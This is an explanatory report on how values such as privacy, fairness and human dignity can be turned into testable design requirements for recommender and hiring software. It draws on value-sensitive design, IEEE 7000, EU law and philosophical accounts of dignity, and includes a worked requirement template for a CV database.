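# Turning human dignity and fairness into design requirements for recommendation and hiring systems

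## The systems, the people they affect and the gap between principle and specification

A recommender is software that selects and orders items or people for someone to look at, such as the videos on a site's home page or the suggested candidates on a recruiter's screen. A hiring tool is software that finds, screens, ranks, interviews or scores job applicants. Laws, ethics codes and company principles require the makers of such software to respect human dignity and to be fair. Engineers still have to decide what the software should do differently as a result, and auditors need a way to check whether it does.

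### What a recommender does

Most large recommenders work in stages because a precise model can't examine every item in the time a page takes to load. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* describes three stages. Candidate generation narrows the collection, on YouTube from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Scoring then uses a more precise model to pick around ten of these to show. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order for considerations outside the score, for example by removing items the user has explicitly disliked or raising newer ones.

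The scoring model usually predicts behaviour. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, gives click-through rate (how often people click an item they see) and dwell time (how long they stay with it) as typical targets. It places fairness at the re-ranking stage, alongside diversity and monetization, and Google's overview also mentions fairness there. But a re-ranker can move up only items that are still on the list, so a fairness rule at this stage can't help musicians or job seekers whom candidate generation has already dropped.

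Recommendation systems usually run in these stages, though some no longer do. *TGR* (2026), a paper on industrial recommenders, describes the staged pipeline as the common design of the past decade and lists systems that now merge or replace parts of it. It argues that separately trained stages, each discarding candidates, lose information and are optimized for mismatched goals. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) replaced more than 15 candidate generators, a pre-ranker and a final ranker with a single model at Yandex Music, a streaming service, and the number of active users rose by 1.41% in a live experiment. Requirements are therefore more likely to survive a redesign if they cover the list that people actually see rather than a stage, such as re-ranking, that may be removed.

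### Where software enters hiring

Employers can use software at any stage of hiring, from announcing a vacancy to signing a contract. In advertising, it selects who sees the job advertisement. In sourcing, it searches databases of CVs or profiles for people who have not applied. Once applications arrive, screening tools check them against criteria such as a licence or a language and set some aside. Ranking tools put the rest in order, and a recruiter who has one afternoon to review two hundred applications will probably read from the top. Some tools also conduct or score interviews, by chat or by video. At selection, the scores from earlier steps contribute to a decision that a manager usually signs.

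The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, covers much of this ground in its list of high-risk uses. The adopted text, which the Council of the EU published, names the placing of targeted job advertisements, the analysis and filtering of applications, and the evaluation of candidates. (The duties that follow from being on the list apply to employment systems only from 2 December 2027, according to a law firm's briefing, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.)

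People excluded early in the hiring process are less likely to know it than those rejected later. An applicant who fails an interview generally finds out. Someone who never saw the advertisement, or whose CV was passed over in a sourcing search, has no decision to complain about and may not know there was a job. A team that looks for unfairness only in complaints will therefore hear mostly about the late stages.

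Sourcing is also the stage where hiring tools are recommenders. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, describe a system in use at Jobindex, a recruitment agency that runs Denmark's largest job portal and holds more than 160,000 CVs. When a company pays for recruiting help, a model predicts how well CVs match the job posting, based on the text of both. The system shows the recruiter the highest-scoring CVs before the recruiter starts searching. The recruiter may use or ignore these suggestions, searches further, and then contacts a shortlist of people to encourage them to apply.

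A music service ranks songs in broadly the same way, but a hiring system ranks people who need an income, and most of them do not know they have been ranked.

### Who has a stake

A stakeholder is anyone who uses a system or whom it affects, including people who never touch it. Kaya and Bogers sort the stakeholders of the Jobindex system into four roles, using terms from research on recommenders that serve several parties at once:

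- Consumers receive the list. Here they are the recruiters.
- Providers supply what is on the list. Here they are the job seekers, whose CVs the system ranks.
- Downstream stakeholders never see the list but live with the choices that others make from it. Here they are the companies with a vacancy.
- The system stakeholder operates the recommender and has interests of its own. Here it is the recruitment agency.

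Whether someone is a consumer or a provider depends on how the software is used. If the same portal recommends jobs to job seekers, the job seekers become the consumers and the companies become the providers, so a requirement written to protect "the user" now protects someone else. Product teams can easily miss this because they are used to asking what the user wants. In candidate recommendation, the user is a recruiter, but the candidate has the most to lose.

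Kaya and Bogers argue that recruiters, companies and the agency all have legitimate concerns about fairness, and that earlier empirical work on hiring had studied single parties in isolation. But they do not treat the possible harms as alike. A job seeker can suffer discrimination or lose the chance of a job, which they call severe. Listing the four roles helps a team make sure it has not forgotten anyone, but it is not a reason to weigh them equally.

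People whose CVs are not in the database fit the scheme poorly. They are not providers, but a company that fills its vacancies through such a system may never consider them, so a team has to add them to the list of affected people itself.

### Where law and guidelines name dignity and fairness

The highest-ranking European source is Article 1 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, which says "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." The official explanations, reprinted on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 1* page, describe dignity as both a right in itself and "the real basis of fundamental rights". According to them, this means that nobody may use another Charter right to harm a person's dignity, and that dignity must be respected even where the law restricts some other right. The explanations guide interpretation but do not have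 the force of law. Neither the article nor the explanations contain anything specific enough for an engineer to implement.

The AI Act comes closer to engineering but is no more definite on this word. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, counted six uses of "dignity" in the Act, which presents it both as a value and as a right and never defines it. All six are in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles that explain the purpose of a law and impose no duties of their own. They concern the following:

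- the meaning of human oversight (recital 27)
- manipulative uses of AI (recital 28)
- social scoring (recital 31)
- the rights to consider when classifying a system as high-risk (recital 48)
- decisions about public benefits (recital 58)
- access for people with disabilities (recital 80)

Recital 57, which explains why hiring systems are high-risk, does not mention dignity. It cites effects on career prospects, livelihoods and workers' rights, and the danger of perpetuating old patterns of discrimination, for example against women or certain age groups. Dignity applies to hiring only indirectly, through the general list of rights in recital 48.

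An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions dignity twice more. Its recital 11 gives the dignity of victims as one reason to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Under recital 12, the ban covers realistic images of an identifiable person that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not cartoons. It also applies to the provider of a system that was not built for this purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and reasonable safeguards are missing. The word "reasonable" leaves room for argument, but a tester could still check an image generator against these criteria, which would be impossible with the word "dignity" alone. The law has not turned dignity into similar criteria for recommenders and hiring tools.

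Ethics guidelines repeat the same values at greater length. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) summarises how an expert group appointed by the European Commission developed its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group started from broad principles, including human dignity and fairness, and turned them into seven requirements. Under one of these, "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", systems must avoid biases that could unfairly disadvantage individuals or vulnerable groups. Because this requirement still relies on the word "unfairly", it doesn't clarify what fairness demands. Recital 27 of the AI Act refers to these guidelines and calls for developers to translate the principles into the design of AI models "when possible".

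Rueda and colleagues report that dignity is among the most frequently repeated principles in AI ethics guidelines, often without a definition. Writers have used it both to defend and to oppose care robots for elderly people. A team therefore cannot take from those guidelines what dignity could mean for a recommender, a question this report takes up later.

### Principles, requirements and proxies

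A principle is a statement of what matters, such as "The hiring tool must respect the dignity of applicants." A design requirement is a statement about a system, or the process around it, that a test can show to be met or not met. An example is "Within five working days of rejecting an application, the tool sends the applicant a message naming the job criterion that the application did not meet." An auditor can test this by sampling rejections, comparing the dates and checking each message against the recorded reason. Two auditors working separately should agree on whether the tool meets this requirement, but they could argue at length about whether it respects applicants' dignity.

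The message in this invented example is at most one thing that respect for applicants' dignity might call for in this setting, and requiring it is worthwhile only if somebody can explain why. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, describe a deep divide between the abstract language of values and the language of design requirements. They criticise engineers for building technical remedies for discrimination without studying the setting or asking the people affected, and advocates of ethical AI for often saying little about how to proceed beyond stressing transparency and fairness. To connect values to requirements, they use a values hierarchy, a diagram that records why each requirement serves the value above it. They also point out that a requirement may concern people and organisations as well as code, so one could be that a recruiter reads every application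 the tool marks as doubtful.

Testing usually means measuring, but dignity and fairness cannot be measured directly. Teams therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the concept. For example, visitors to an unfamiliar town might choose a restaurant by the length of its queue because they cannot taste the food from the street. This often works, but a queue also grows when the kitchen is slow or the place next door has closed, and an owner who learns how visitors choose can lengthen the queue by removing tables. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to capture. In this example, it is how well the length of the queue reflects the quality of the food.

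Recommenders depend on proxies even before anyone adds ethical requirements. When the social network X published the code behind its feed in January 2026, the trade outlet PPC Land described a system that gathers posts from accounts a user follows, adds others from across the platform and ranks them by predicted engagement. Engagement is easy to count, but it is a doubtful measure of what people value, since a person may reply to a post because it was insulting. The match score at Jobindex is also a proxy. The model uses only the text of a posting and a CV, so a good welder with a badly written CV may score below a mediocre one with a polished CV. A fairness test that treats such scores as the truth about who is suitable will include their errors.

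One recurring hazard in this work is a requirement so vague that no system could be shown to fail it. "The system shall avoid unfair bias" specifies no group, comparison or threshold, so a team can declare it met on the day it is written, and no later evidence will prove the team wrong. It also takes the place of a requirement that could have exposed a problem.

The other hazard is a requirement that can be tested but no longer serves the principle behind it. In the rejection message example, a tool could send every unsuccessful applicant the line "Your application did not meet the criterion: relevant experience." The message would pass the test because it arrives on time and names a criterion that matches the log, but the applicant would learn nothing and the recruiter would give the case no more thought than before. Similarly, an agency might require women to make up half of every list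 of suggested candidates. A list of twenty with all ten women at the bottom would comply, but a recruiter who stopped reading at the tenth name would see none of them.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven call this danger the "formalism trap", a term they take from Andrew Selbst and colleagues. A formula cannot hold the whole meaning of a concept like fairness, which may depend on procedure and context and which people continue to contest. Kaya and Bogers apply the term to research on recommenders, most of which, they say, tries to account for fairness through mathematics alone. They recommend adding qualitative goals and the views of the people involved. That seems right, provided that teams keep their measurements. A team that drops them because they are incomplete is left with principles it cannot test. It helps to write the reason for each test next to it. A tester who knows that the rejection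 message was meant to give applicants useful information will notice if they all receive the same one.

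## Turning a value into norms and testable requirements

A team cannot test the requirement "The system shall respect privacy" as written. Van de Poel's handbook chapter *Design for values* (2024) describes two steps toward a testable requirement. The first, conceptualisation, is deciding what the value means in general. The second, specification, is working out what that meaning requires of a particular system in a particular setting.

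### Deciding what the value means

Van de Poel finds at least three conceptions of informational privacy in moral and legal writing, and shows that each would produce a different health app. They would also produce different databases of CVs:

- **Secrecy.** Information about a person is private if others do not know it. The database would hold as little as possible, remove names where it could and delete CVs after a set time.
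- **Control.** People decide who receives their information and for what purpose. The database would need a page where job seekers make and change these choices, and a record of what they chose.
- **Contextual integrity.** Information should go only where the setting makes it appropriate, which is why most people would show medical data to a doctor but not to an employer. The database would need rules, agreed in advance, about who may receive a CV.

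Defining privacy as strict secrecy would defeat the purpose of a database that people joined in order to be found. Defining it as control is usually compatible with defining it as contextual integrity, but the two differ when a job seeker agrees to let the agency sell their CV to advertisers. Informed agreement makes the sale acceptable if privacy means control, but under contextual integrity the sale may still be wrong, because people hand over a CV to get a job.

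Teams can easily skip turning a value like privacy into norms, since everyone already agrees that it matters. Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a report on a lecture by van de Poel, repeats an example from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum. Designers of a hospital records system might protect privacy by letting only authorised staff open particular fields. A critic who understands privacy as control could object that only the patient should have access by default. In *A framework for designing for divergent values*, Bos de Vos (2020) warns that people who assume they share a goal may be pursuing different things, and that the hidden conflict can escalate when a colleague leaves or a requirement changes.

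Conceptualisation also means questioning what stakeholders say they value. Van de Poel points out that some people find it important to treat others differently because of gender, race or age, but that does not make discrimination valuable. An employer who asks a hiring tool for "a young team" has stated a preference, and the designers have to ask what reasons support it. Van de Poel suggests that the parties deliberate on the answer together, rather than leaving it to the designers or their clients alone.

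### The values hierarchy

Specification produces the values hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm states what respecting the value requires in one setting, without technical detail. In the lecture, van de Poel used the housing of laying hens as an example. Animal welfare is the value, one norm is that each hen should have enough living space, and the requirements include at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. The Delft Design for Values Institute report proposes a fourth level, directly below the value, for the chosen conception of that value. This is a sensible addition because the norms and requirements depend on which conception is chosen, and a three-level diagram leaves that choice out.

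Each lower element exists "for the sake of" the one above it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven, drawing on van de Poel's earlier work, distinguish four forms of this relation, which could look like this in a CV database:

- **Means.** Hiding a CV from the person's current employer is a means to keeping a job search confidential.
- **Contributing goal.** The data team aims to have fewer than 1% of CVs go two years without an update. Reaching that goal contributes to privacy because fewer people stay on view after they have stopped looking.
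- **Enabler.** A log of who opened each CV protects nobody directly, but it enables a job seeker to discover and challenge improper access.
- **Removal of an obstacle.** If people can withdraw a CV only by telephoning during office hours, a delete button removes an obstacle to control.

When the relation is named, a tester knows what would count against it. For instance, even a complete log enables nothing if job seekers can't see it.

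The links are not deductive. Someone can accept the value of privacy and reject the norm "hide the CV from the current employer" without contradicting themselves. In Aizenberg and van den Hoven's example, stakeholders interpret privacy as informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. They then specify consent as an explicit opt-in and confidentiality as homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data that stay encrypted. In another setting the same norms might be insufficient or irrelevant. A team therefore has to argue that each norm is an appropriate response to the value and that the norms together are enough.

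Because each link is a separate claim, the diagram can show where people disagree. Van de Poel lists four possible points of disagreement: whether a value is relevant to the task, how important it is compared with others, which conception of it is best, and how to specify it in this context. A recruitment agency and a job seeker might agree that privacy matters and that it means control, but disagree about whether consent should expire after a year. That dispute is much narrower than one about whether the agency "cares about privacy". The lecture report suggests drawing a separate hierarchy for each party and comparing them. Sometimes the parties can agree on a requirement for different reasons.

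A team can also build the diagram from the bottom up. For existing systems, IoF2020's practical guide *How do we integrate these values in our solution* recommends starting from current requirements and looking for the motivation behind them. For example, a rule that hides CVs after twelve months of inactivity may have been written to keep searches fast. If so, someone could remove it if the search engine became faster.

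### Value Sensitive Design

The best-known source of methods for filling in a hierarchy is Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed in human-computer interaction research. It combines three kinds of investigation. The conceptual investigation identifies the stakeholders and values and proposes what the values mean. The empirical investigation examines what stakeholders need, think and experience, through interviews, surveys, observation or value scenarios (imagined stories about a technology's use, including its misuse and long-term effects). The technical investigation builds and evaluates designs that support the values.

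The investigations can overlap, and the findings of one often reopen another. Suppose the team behind a CV database begins with recruiters and job seekers. It reads some CVs and notices that they also contain the names and phone numbers of referees, who never agreed to be in a database. Interviews then reveal that job seekers worry less about hackers than about their own boss. The team builds a filter to hide CVs from current employers, tests it and finds that a subsidiary with a different name can still see them. The team must then return to the conceptual question of who counts as an employer.

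Aizenberg and van den Hoven advise designers who run these conversations to postpone the obvious technical solution so that people with less influence can propose others. They also advise treating a participant's silence as a reason to stop and check whether someone has been shut out.

Critics have argued that Value Sensitive Design lacks a way to separate moral values from mere preferences. Van de Poel reports this complaint and the opposite one, that the method assumes too many universal values. The larger difficulty is a lack of evidence, since van de Poel sees few good examples in which a team handled several values throughout a design and somebody then systematically evaluated the result. Van de Poel also sees no good methods for validating that a finished design embodies the intended values. *Supporting Value-Aware Software Engineering Through Traceability and Value Tactics* (2025)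 similarly finds no mature approach to treating values as a primary concern in software engineering.

### IEEE 7000, a standard for the process

IEEE, an engineering association, approved the standard IEEE 7000-2021 in June 2021. It standardises the process for addressing ethical concerns during design and leaves the resulting values and thresholds to each project. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) is the same text, adopted as an international standard. Using the standard is voluntary, and its front matter warns that following it does not amount to complying with the law.

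Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* lists four main processes: exploring the context, eliciting and prioritising values, identifying ethical value requirements, and risk-based design. A fifth process manages transparency throughout. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how a team works through these processes. Both authors helped write the standard, Spiekermann as vice-chair of the working group.

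The team first describes the intended system and where people will use it. The team and stakeholders then ask three questions, each based on a moral theory. What values would the system affect, for better or worse, if many people used it? How would it affect people's character in the long run? Which personal principles that team members would want to preserve in society does it affect? The team groups the answers into core values, such as privacy, and the qualities that make up each value, such as informed consent. Because stakeholders rarely mention every quality, the team completes the list from law and philosophy. Managers and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values, using criteria that include not treating people merely as a means.

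For each pair of core value and quality, the team writes an ethical value requirement, which may be organisational or technical. Spiekermann and Winkler's example for consent requires information that is "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople". Two testers could disagree about what counts as "comprehensible", so this is not yet a design requirement. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend adding testable thresholds where possible. One threshold here might be that 45 out of 50 job seekers can correctly name who will see their CV after reading the consent page.

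Where management action alone is not enough, the team identifies what could prevent the requirement from being met (a threat) and designs a measure against it (a control). A document called the Value Register links each control, through a numbered chain, to its threat, requirement, quality and core value. If an engineer later wants to remove a control to speed up the software, the register shows which value the control protects.

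Much of the published evidence comes from people involved in developing the method, and most of it concerns the early stages. In one student exercise, a group that had read a list of values before analysing an indoor tracking system for older shoppers named privacy as the main challenge. Students who had no list but visited the shop and talked to customers found that helpfulness mattered most. Because the groups differed in both respects, the exercise cannot separate the effect of the list from that of the visit. Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, compared the three moral questions with ordinary product planning for a courier app, a smart teddy bear and a telemedicine system. Participants produced more than three times as many ideas about values with the moral questions, though more ideas do not guarantee a better system. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with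 Moral Philosophy*, a study with 71 trainee IT professionals, found that mainstream and individual values were over-represented while social and environmental issues received too little attention.

The case closest to hiring is Yoma, a UNICEF-supported platform where, according to the UN's development agency, UNDP, young people fill in a digital CV and sign up for training and work opportunities. The German newspaper article *Digitale Ethik ist ein Weg, wie wir Technologie für die guten Zwecke* (VDI Nachrichten, 2022) reports that the method changed the project from AI-driven talent identification into a community platform. Yoma's chief technology officer told Spiekermann that the approach would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and said he would use it again. This shows that the process can change what a team decides to build, but we can't judge from one executive's estimate whether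 the young users were better off.

Timing also seems to matter. Spiekermann and Winkler report that managers at a telemedicine company had limited willingness to change its business purpose, which was already fixed. In a more recent project, described in IEEE Europe's interview *IEEE 7000 in practice*, the consultancy msg Plaut used the standard on software with an AI assistant for a large Austrian provider of training and career coaching. The consultancy says its workshops built trust with the works council, which represents employees, but it gives no example of a resulting requirement or of a test the software passed.

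### A workshop that produces thresholds

Even with a detailed process, a team is left unsure what to do when it meets with stakeholders. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025), Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues designed two workshops at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, to address this problem. They used an existing app that estimates the risk of flare-ups in people with the lung disease COPD and advises them what to do.

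To prepare, the researchers held a focus group with healthcare professionals and two patients, and turned the dilemmas they heard into three short scenarios. In the first workshop, participants discussed how the app should behave in each scenario. They found it hard to name values, so the facilitator suggested terms for what they had said and, where possible, checked the terms with them. The researchers later sorted the material into ten values, including patient autonomy, well-being and fairness.

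Before the second workshop, the researchers used existing literature to break three of the values down into measurable factors, such as pain or stress. Participants each chose the factors they considered most relevant, then agreed on three as a group and ranked them on a game board. Each factor had a five-point scale, and the group placed coloured chips on each point to mark care at home, medication or contacting a professional as acceptable advice. They then considered combinations of factors and exceptional situations such as a pandemic.

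The participants decided that if two factors led to different advice, the app should give the more cautious advice. They also refused to let staff shortages influence the app's advice to patients. Both decisions are precise enough to program. A hiring team could try the same exercise with chips for "reject automatically", "send to a recruiter" and "invite", and scales for factors such as a gap in employment.

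But only three people attended each workshop, and everyone in the first worked at the researchers' own institute. In the second, participants added shortness of breath, which the researchers had missed, and borrowed a scale for urgency to measure it. Ziegfeld and colleagues say the method needs testing with more representative participants. They also say they do not yet know how to turn such discussions into a mathematical model or reconcile groups with competing interests. The workshops are best treated as a promising way to draft thresholds, but a team would then have to check those thresholds with many more people.

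### From privacy to a requirement for a CV database

Suppose an agency adopts contextual integrity as its conception of privacy and interviews job seekers. Many fear that their employer will find out they are looking for another job and pass them over for promotion. The agency writes this norm: "A person's current employer must not learn from the database that the person is looking for work."

A first attempt at a requirement might be "The system hides CVs from current employers." This leaves gaps. The employer may belong to a group of companies with different names, or an outside recruiter may search on its behalf. Even with the CV hidden, a message such as "1 match: nurse, night shifts, small town" could identify someone. A finished requirement has to close these gaps and specify who will act if it is not met. The following template does this in seven fields, with entries invented for the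 example.

| Field | What it settles | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Whom the requirement protects | Everyone whose CV names a current employer |
| Behaviour | What the system or its staff must do | Searches, suggestions, alerts and exports made by or for that employer, or another company in its group, neither show the CV nor count it as a match |
| Measure | What the tester counts | People in the sample whose CV appears or is counted |
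| Threshold | What result is acceptable | 0 out of 500 |
| Test | How and when someone checks | Each month, a tester from outside the search team draws 500 people at random, looks up their employers' company groups and runs searches that fit their CVs |
| Owner | Who answers for the result | The head of search, by name |
| On failure | What happens next | The agency suspends the employer's searches that day, tells the affected people within two working days and releases no new search software until it has fixed the cause |

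When a random sample of *n* cases contains no failures, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For a sample of 500 people, that limit is 0.6%, so up to 600 of 100,000 employed job seekers could still be exposed. Twelve monthly tests without a failure, each on a new sample of 500, would lower the limit to 0.05%, or 50 people, as long as the software did not change in the meantime. Whether that is low enough depends on the harm to those 50 people, which these statistics don't measure.

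A single requirement is rarely enough to satisfy a norm. *The 10 Principles of Value*, a book chapter on ethical engineering, argues that a privacy-friendly image on an airport body scanner would not satisfy people if the airport sold the full-resolution version to data dealers. Similarly, the search filter would achieve little if the agency emailed complete candidate lists to its clients. A second requirement could therefore be that recruiters get a person's permission before naming them to any company, verified by a monthly check of sent messages.

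As requirements multiply, they begin to conflict. A rule that every employee must hear about internal vacancies conflicts with the filter if the employer uses the same database to fill those vacancies. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents a way to write social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements so that software can detect such conflicts at the design stage, and demonstrates it on a network of medical body sensors. The software can only compare rules that someone has written, so it won't detect a missing one.

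### Where the procedure goes wrong

Because a team chooses whom to consult, it can follow every step and still get a poor result. Colleagues are easy to recruit and account managers speak for clients, but rejected applicants have usually gone by the time a workshop takes place. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and still be morally unacceptable. Aizenberg and van den Hoven leave open who should decide which stakeholders to include and whether an outside body should certify the process. Until someone settles these questions, a team can at least publish whom it consulted, how it found them and which affected groups were absent, so that a reviewer can see, for example, if a privacy requirement for job seekers came from four recruiters.

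Teams also tend to choose requirements that are easy to measure. Encryption of stored CVs is easy to verify and stops a thief who copies the disk, but it doesn't stop the boss who logs in with a valid account, which is what the job seekers in the example feared. A participant at van de Poel's lecture observed that what is easy to measure is not necessarily valuable. In the hen example, an inspector can check the required 450 cm² with a ruler, but that is only about three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and many people would deny that it gives a hen enough living space. Before accepting a requirement, a team can try to describe a system that passes the test but still violates the norm. If this is easy to do, the requirement needs more work.

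Finally, the procedure starts once there is something to design. Someone at the lecture asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should refuse to design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question is morally important but said that the approach does not cover it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven do allow for refusal. They argue that if no available design satisfies an important norm, the hierarchy shows which values and rights would suffer, and the responsible decision may be to reject AI for that purpose, much as a car that fails its safety standards is kept off the road. A team that has already built a prototype will be tempted to weaken the norm instead, so it would be wise to write down, before development starts, which failed requirements would end the project and who has the authority to end it.

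### What a formal requirement can lose

Even a team that avoids these mistakes can fall into the formalism trap. Selbst and co-authors, as quoted by Aizenberg and van den Hoven, describe fairness as potentially "procedural, contextual, and contestable", and a formula may leave out any of these aspects. Two applicants with identical scores have not been treated equally fairly if only one had the chance to correct an error in the record (procedural). Demanding flawless Danish may be fair for a translator but unfair for a warehouse worker (contextual). People still disagree about what makes someone a good employee, but a scoring model has to use one definition (contestable). Aizenberg and van den Hoven add that employees who cannot challenge such a score have to adapt to the model's definition of a good employee.

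They reply that some of the requirements should apply to people and procedures. Their example is a university that wants to automate course advice. Software could match courses to a student's grades, but a conversation with a counsellor also builds trust and may uncover interests the student had not considered. The university could therefore require that a counsellor meet every student, and use the software to prepare for the meeting. A hiring team could similarly require that applicants be able to dispute a rejection and that a recruiter with the power to reverse it reply within ten days.

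This answers the procedural part of the objection well, and setting separate requirements for different jobs partly answers the contextual part. Contestability is harder to address, because setting any threshold settles an argument at least for a while. A team can give each requirement an expiry date and let affected people ask for an earlier review, but somebody still has to decide which objections are strong enough to change it. People can also follow a procedure without serving its purpose. A recruiter who upholds every rejection in thirty seconds easily meets a ten-day deadline, so the team would need to check how often appeals succeed and read a sample of the replies.

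## Choosing a definition of dignity that a team can use

A team that puts dignity at the top of a values hierarchy has to define the term before writing any norms, as it would for privacy. Dignity is harder to define because people use the word both for an honour that some earn and for a worth that nobody has to earn.

### Earned status and equal worth

Rueda and colleagues sort the meanings into status dignity, which depends on a person's role or behaviour, and intrinsic dignity, which every human being has. The oldest kind of status dignity belonged to people of high rank who acted accordingly. Another kind is comportment, meaning manners and composure. Stahl's *Dignity* (2023) gives the example of two poor ladies in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* who wear gloves full of holes with an air of special dignity. A person can also earn dignity through merit or virtue, as Nelson Mandela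 did by his fortitude during decades in prison.

Intrinsic dignity has a religious and a philosophical version. In Christian teaching, all human beings have it because God created them in his own image. For Immanuel Kant, it comes from the human capacity to reason and set moral rules for oneself, and it requires people to treat one another as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Kant held that even a vicious man keeps it.

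Suppose a hiring tool sends the strongest applicants a personal reply and leaves everyone else without an answer. A team could defend this if dignity depends on merit, but not if dignity is intrinsic, because then every applicant deserves the same basic courtesy, though not the same result. The EU Charter calls dignity "inviolable", which fits only the intrinsic sense, so a team that cites the Charter has in effect already chosen that definition. Defining dignity as merit would also make for an odd safeguard, since it would protect people less the lower the tool ranked them.

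The people who use a system may not define dignity as the team does. Abou Eddahab-Burke and Bauer interviewed 20 residents of the Rotterdam region for *Exploring designing for dignity in the context of digital community platforms* (2026) and collected 14 definitions, including respect, self-worth, freedom, pride, humility and obedience to God. Eight participants thought that people are born with dignity, six that they acquire it, five that both are true, and one that people choose it. In Verasight's *Americans most define dignity as respect* (2023), a survey of 2,000 people, 62% described dignity as respect, 38% as a human right and 18% as their achievements. Some gave more than one answer. If a team asks users whether a system respected their dignity without defining it, the team will combine answers based on different definitions.

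### What software can do to something nobody can lose

If nobody can take away or reduce intrinsic dignity, a hiring tool cannot damage it, and a requirement to protect it seems pointless. Rueda and colleagues raise this puzzle in discussing autonomous weapons. They suggest a charitable reading, in which people who complain of a violation most likely mean that somebody treated a person as if they had no dignity, even though they still had it.

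This answer suits engineering because it applies the requirement to the conduct of others, which a tester can observe, rather than to a property of the person, which no test can detect. Similarly, the aid agency CRS (2025) explains that its questionnaires for people in its projects measure respect for dignity rather than dignity itself, because dignity is inherent.

A team still needs to know what treating someone as if they had no dignity looks like. Aizenberg and van den Hoven take a list from the philosopher Moshe Halbertal, who approaches dignity through the things people experience as violations of it:

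- **Humiliation** is putting someone in a state of helplessness or insignificance, or taking away their control over how others represent them.
- **Instrumentalisation** is treating someone as exchangeable and merely as a means to an end.
- **Rejection of one's gift** is making someone superfluous, or failing to acknowledge their contribution, aspirations and potential.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven apply the list to AI. Opaque and biased decisions humiliate people by leaving them helpless. Large-scale data collection for advertising treats people as interchangeable data points that serve only to raise profits. Automation can make whole communities of workers both interchangeable and unneeded.

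Control over one's own representation is particularly relevant to software that builds profiles. Aizenberg and van den Hoven warn of "data determinism", in which organisations judge people by what an algorithm predicts they might do or become, instead of by what they have done and intend to do. Their examples include talent and personality assessments for job candidates. Such a test might label an applicant "likely to leave within a year" because people with similar answers did, even if the applicant has moved to the town permanently. The employer then relies on the label instead of the applicant's own account, and the applicant may never see the label.

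The categories need limits, because milder forms of all three occur in decent hiring. An employer uses applicants to fill a vacancy, but not *merely* as means, because they applied for that purpose. Advertising a nonexistent job to collect CVs for training a model would use applicants merely as means. An employer with one vacancy and two hundred applicants has to turn down 199 of them, and if each refusal counted as rejecting a person's gift, no such employer could comply. A team can more usefully define the violation as discarding an application without considering what the person has to offer.

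With these limits, Halbertal's list is the best starting point for a team because it describes events that a tester can look for. But it is incomplete and barely covers what a system might do to support people beyond not harming them.

### Whether to use the word at all

Some critics would rather do without the term "dignity". The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it "a useless concept" in 2003, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later called it "a squishy, subjective notion". In 2023, Stahl asked whether dignity helps to resolve dilemmas about AI or only cuts debate short. In 2025, Rueda and colleagues argued in the journal *Patterns* that people often use dignity as a slogan to stir strong feelings against a technology and stop the conversation without giving reasons. They also argued that people who invoke dignity often mean a more concrete value, such as equality, non-discrimination, autonomy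 or the avoidance of harm, and that the debate would go better if they named it.

The guidelines themselves give this complaint some support. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, use a list of 11 principles that earlier researchers had drawn from 84 AI ethics documents. Those researchers grouped more than a dozen terms under justice and fairness, including equality, redress and non-discrimination. Under dignity they listed only "dignity". (Trust fared no better.)

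Rueda and colleagues accept that the word "dignity" may have legitimate uses, and they don't ask for it to be banned. Green, in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?*, nevertheless reads them as wanting to banish it, and replies that a complex word should be defined instead. Green also points out that dignity has a political function in human rights law, where it helps protect people from atrocities. That is a good reason to keep the word in treaties, but it doesn't help an engineer write a requirement.

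Macklin tests whether the word "dignity" adds anything to an argument by deleting it and seeing what is lost. Stahl, also a co-author of Rueda and colleagues' article, applies this kind of test to the case of Ibrahim Diallo, whom an automated system dismissed from a job in Los Angeles in 2017. A former employee had failed to approve an action, so the system cancelled Diallo's access and sent a barrage of messages, and security staff escorted Diallo from the building "like a thief". Diallo's manager needed three weeks to find the cause. Stahl concludes that the argument doesn't need the concept of dignity, because nobody should be treated like a criminal and lose a job over an opaque system, and the remedy is software that people can understand and overrule.

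The outcome of the test depends on what replaces the word "dignity". If a team writes only "Dismissals must be explainable", a fully documented dismissal could still end with guards marching an innocent person past colleagues. If the team adds "Security staff escort nobody out unless there is evidence of a threat", it covers that harm too and no longer needs the word. But thinking about dignity may have led the team to notice the second harm. Stahl comes close to admitting this in observing that the case involves something hard to describe, related to how others see a person and how that affects self-respect.

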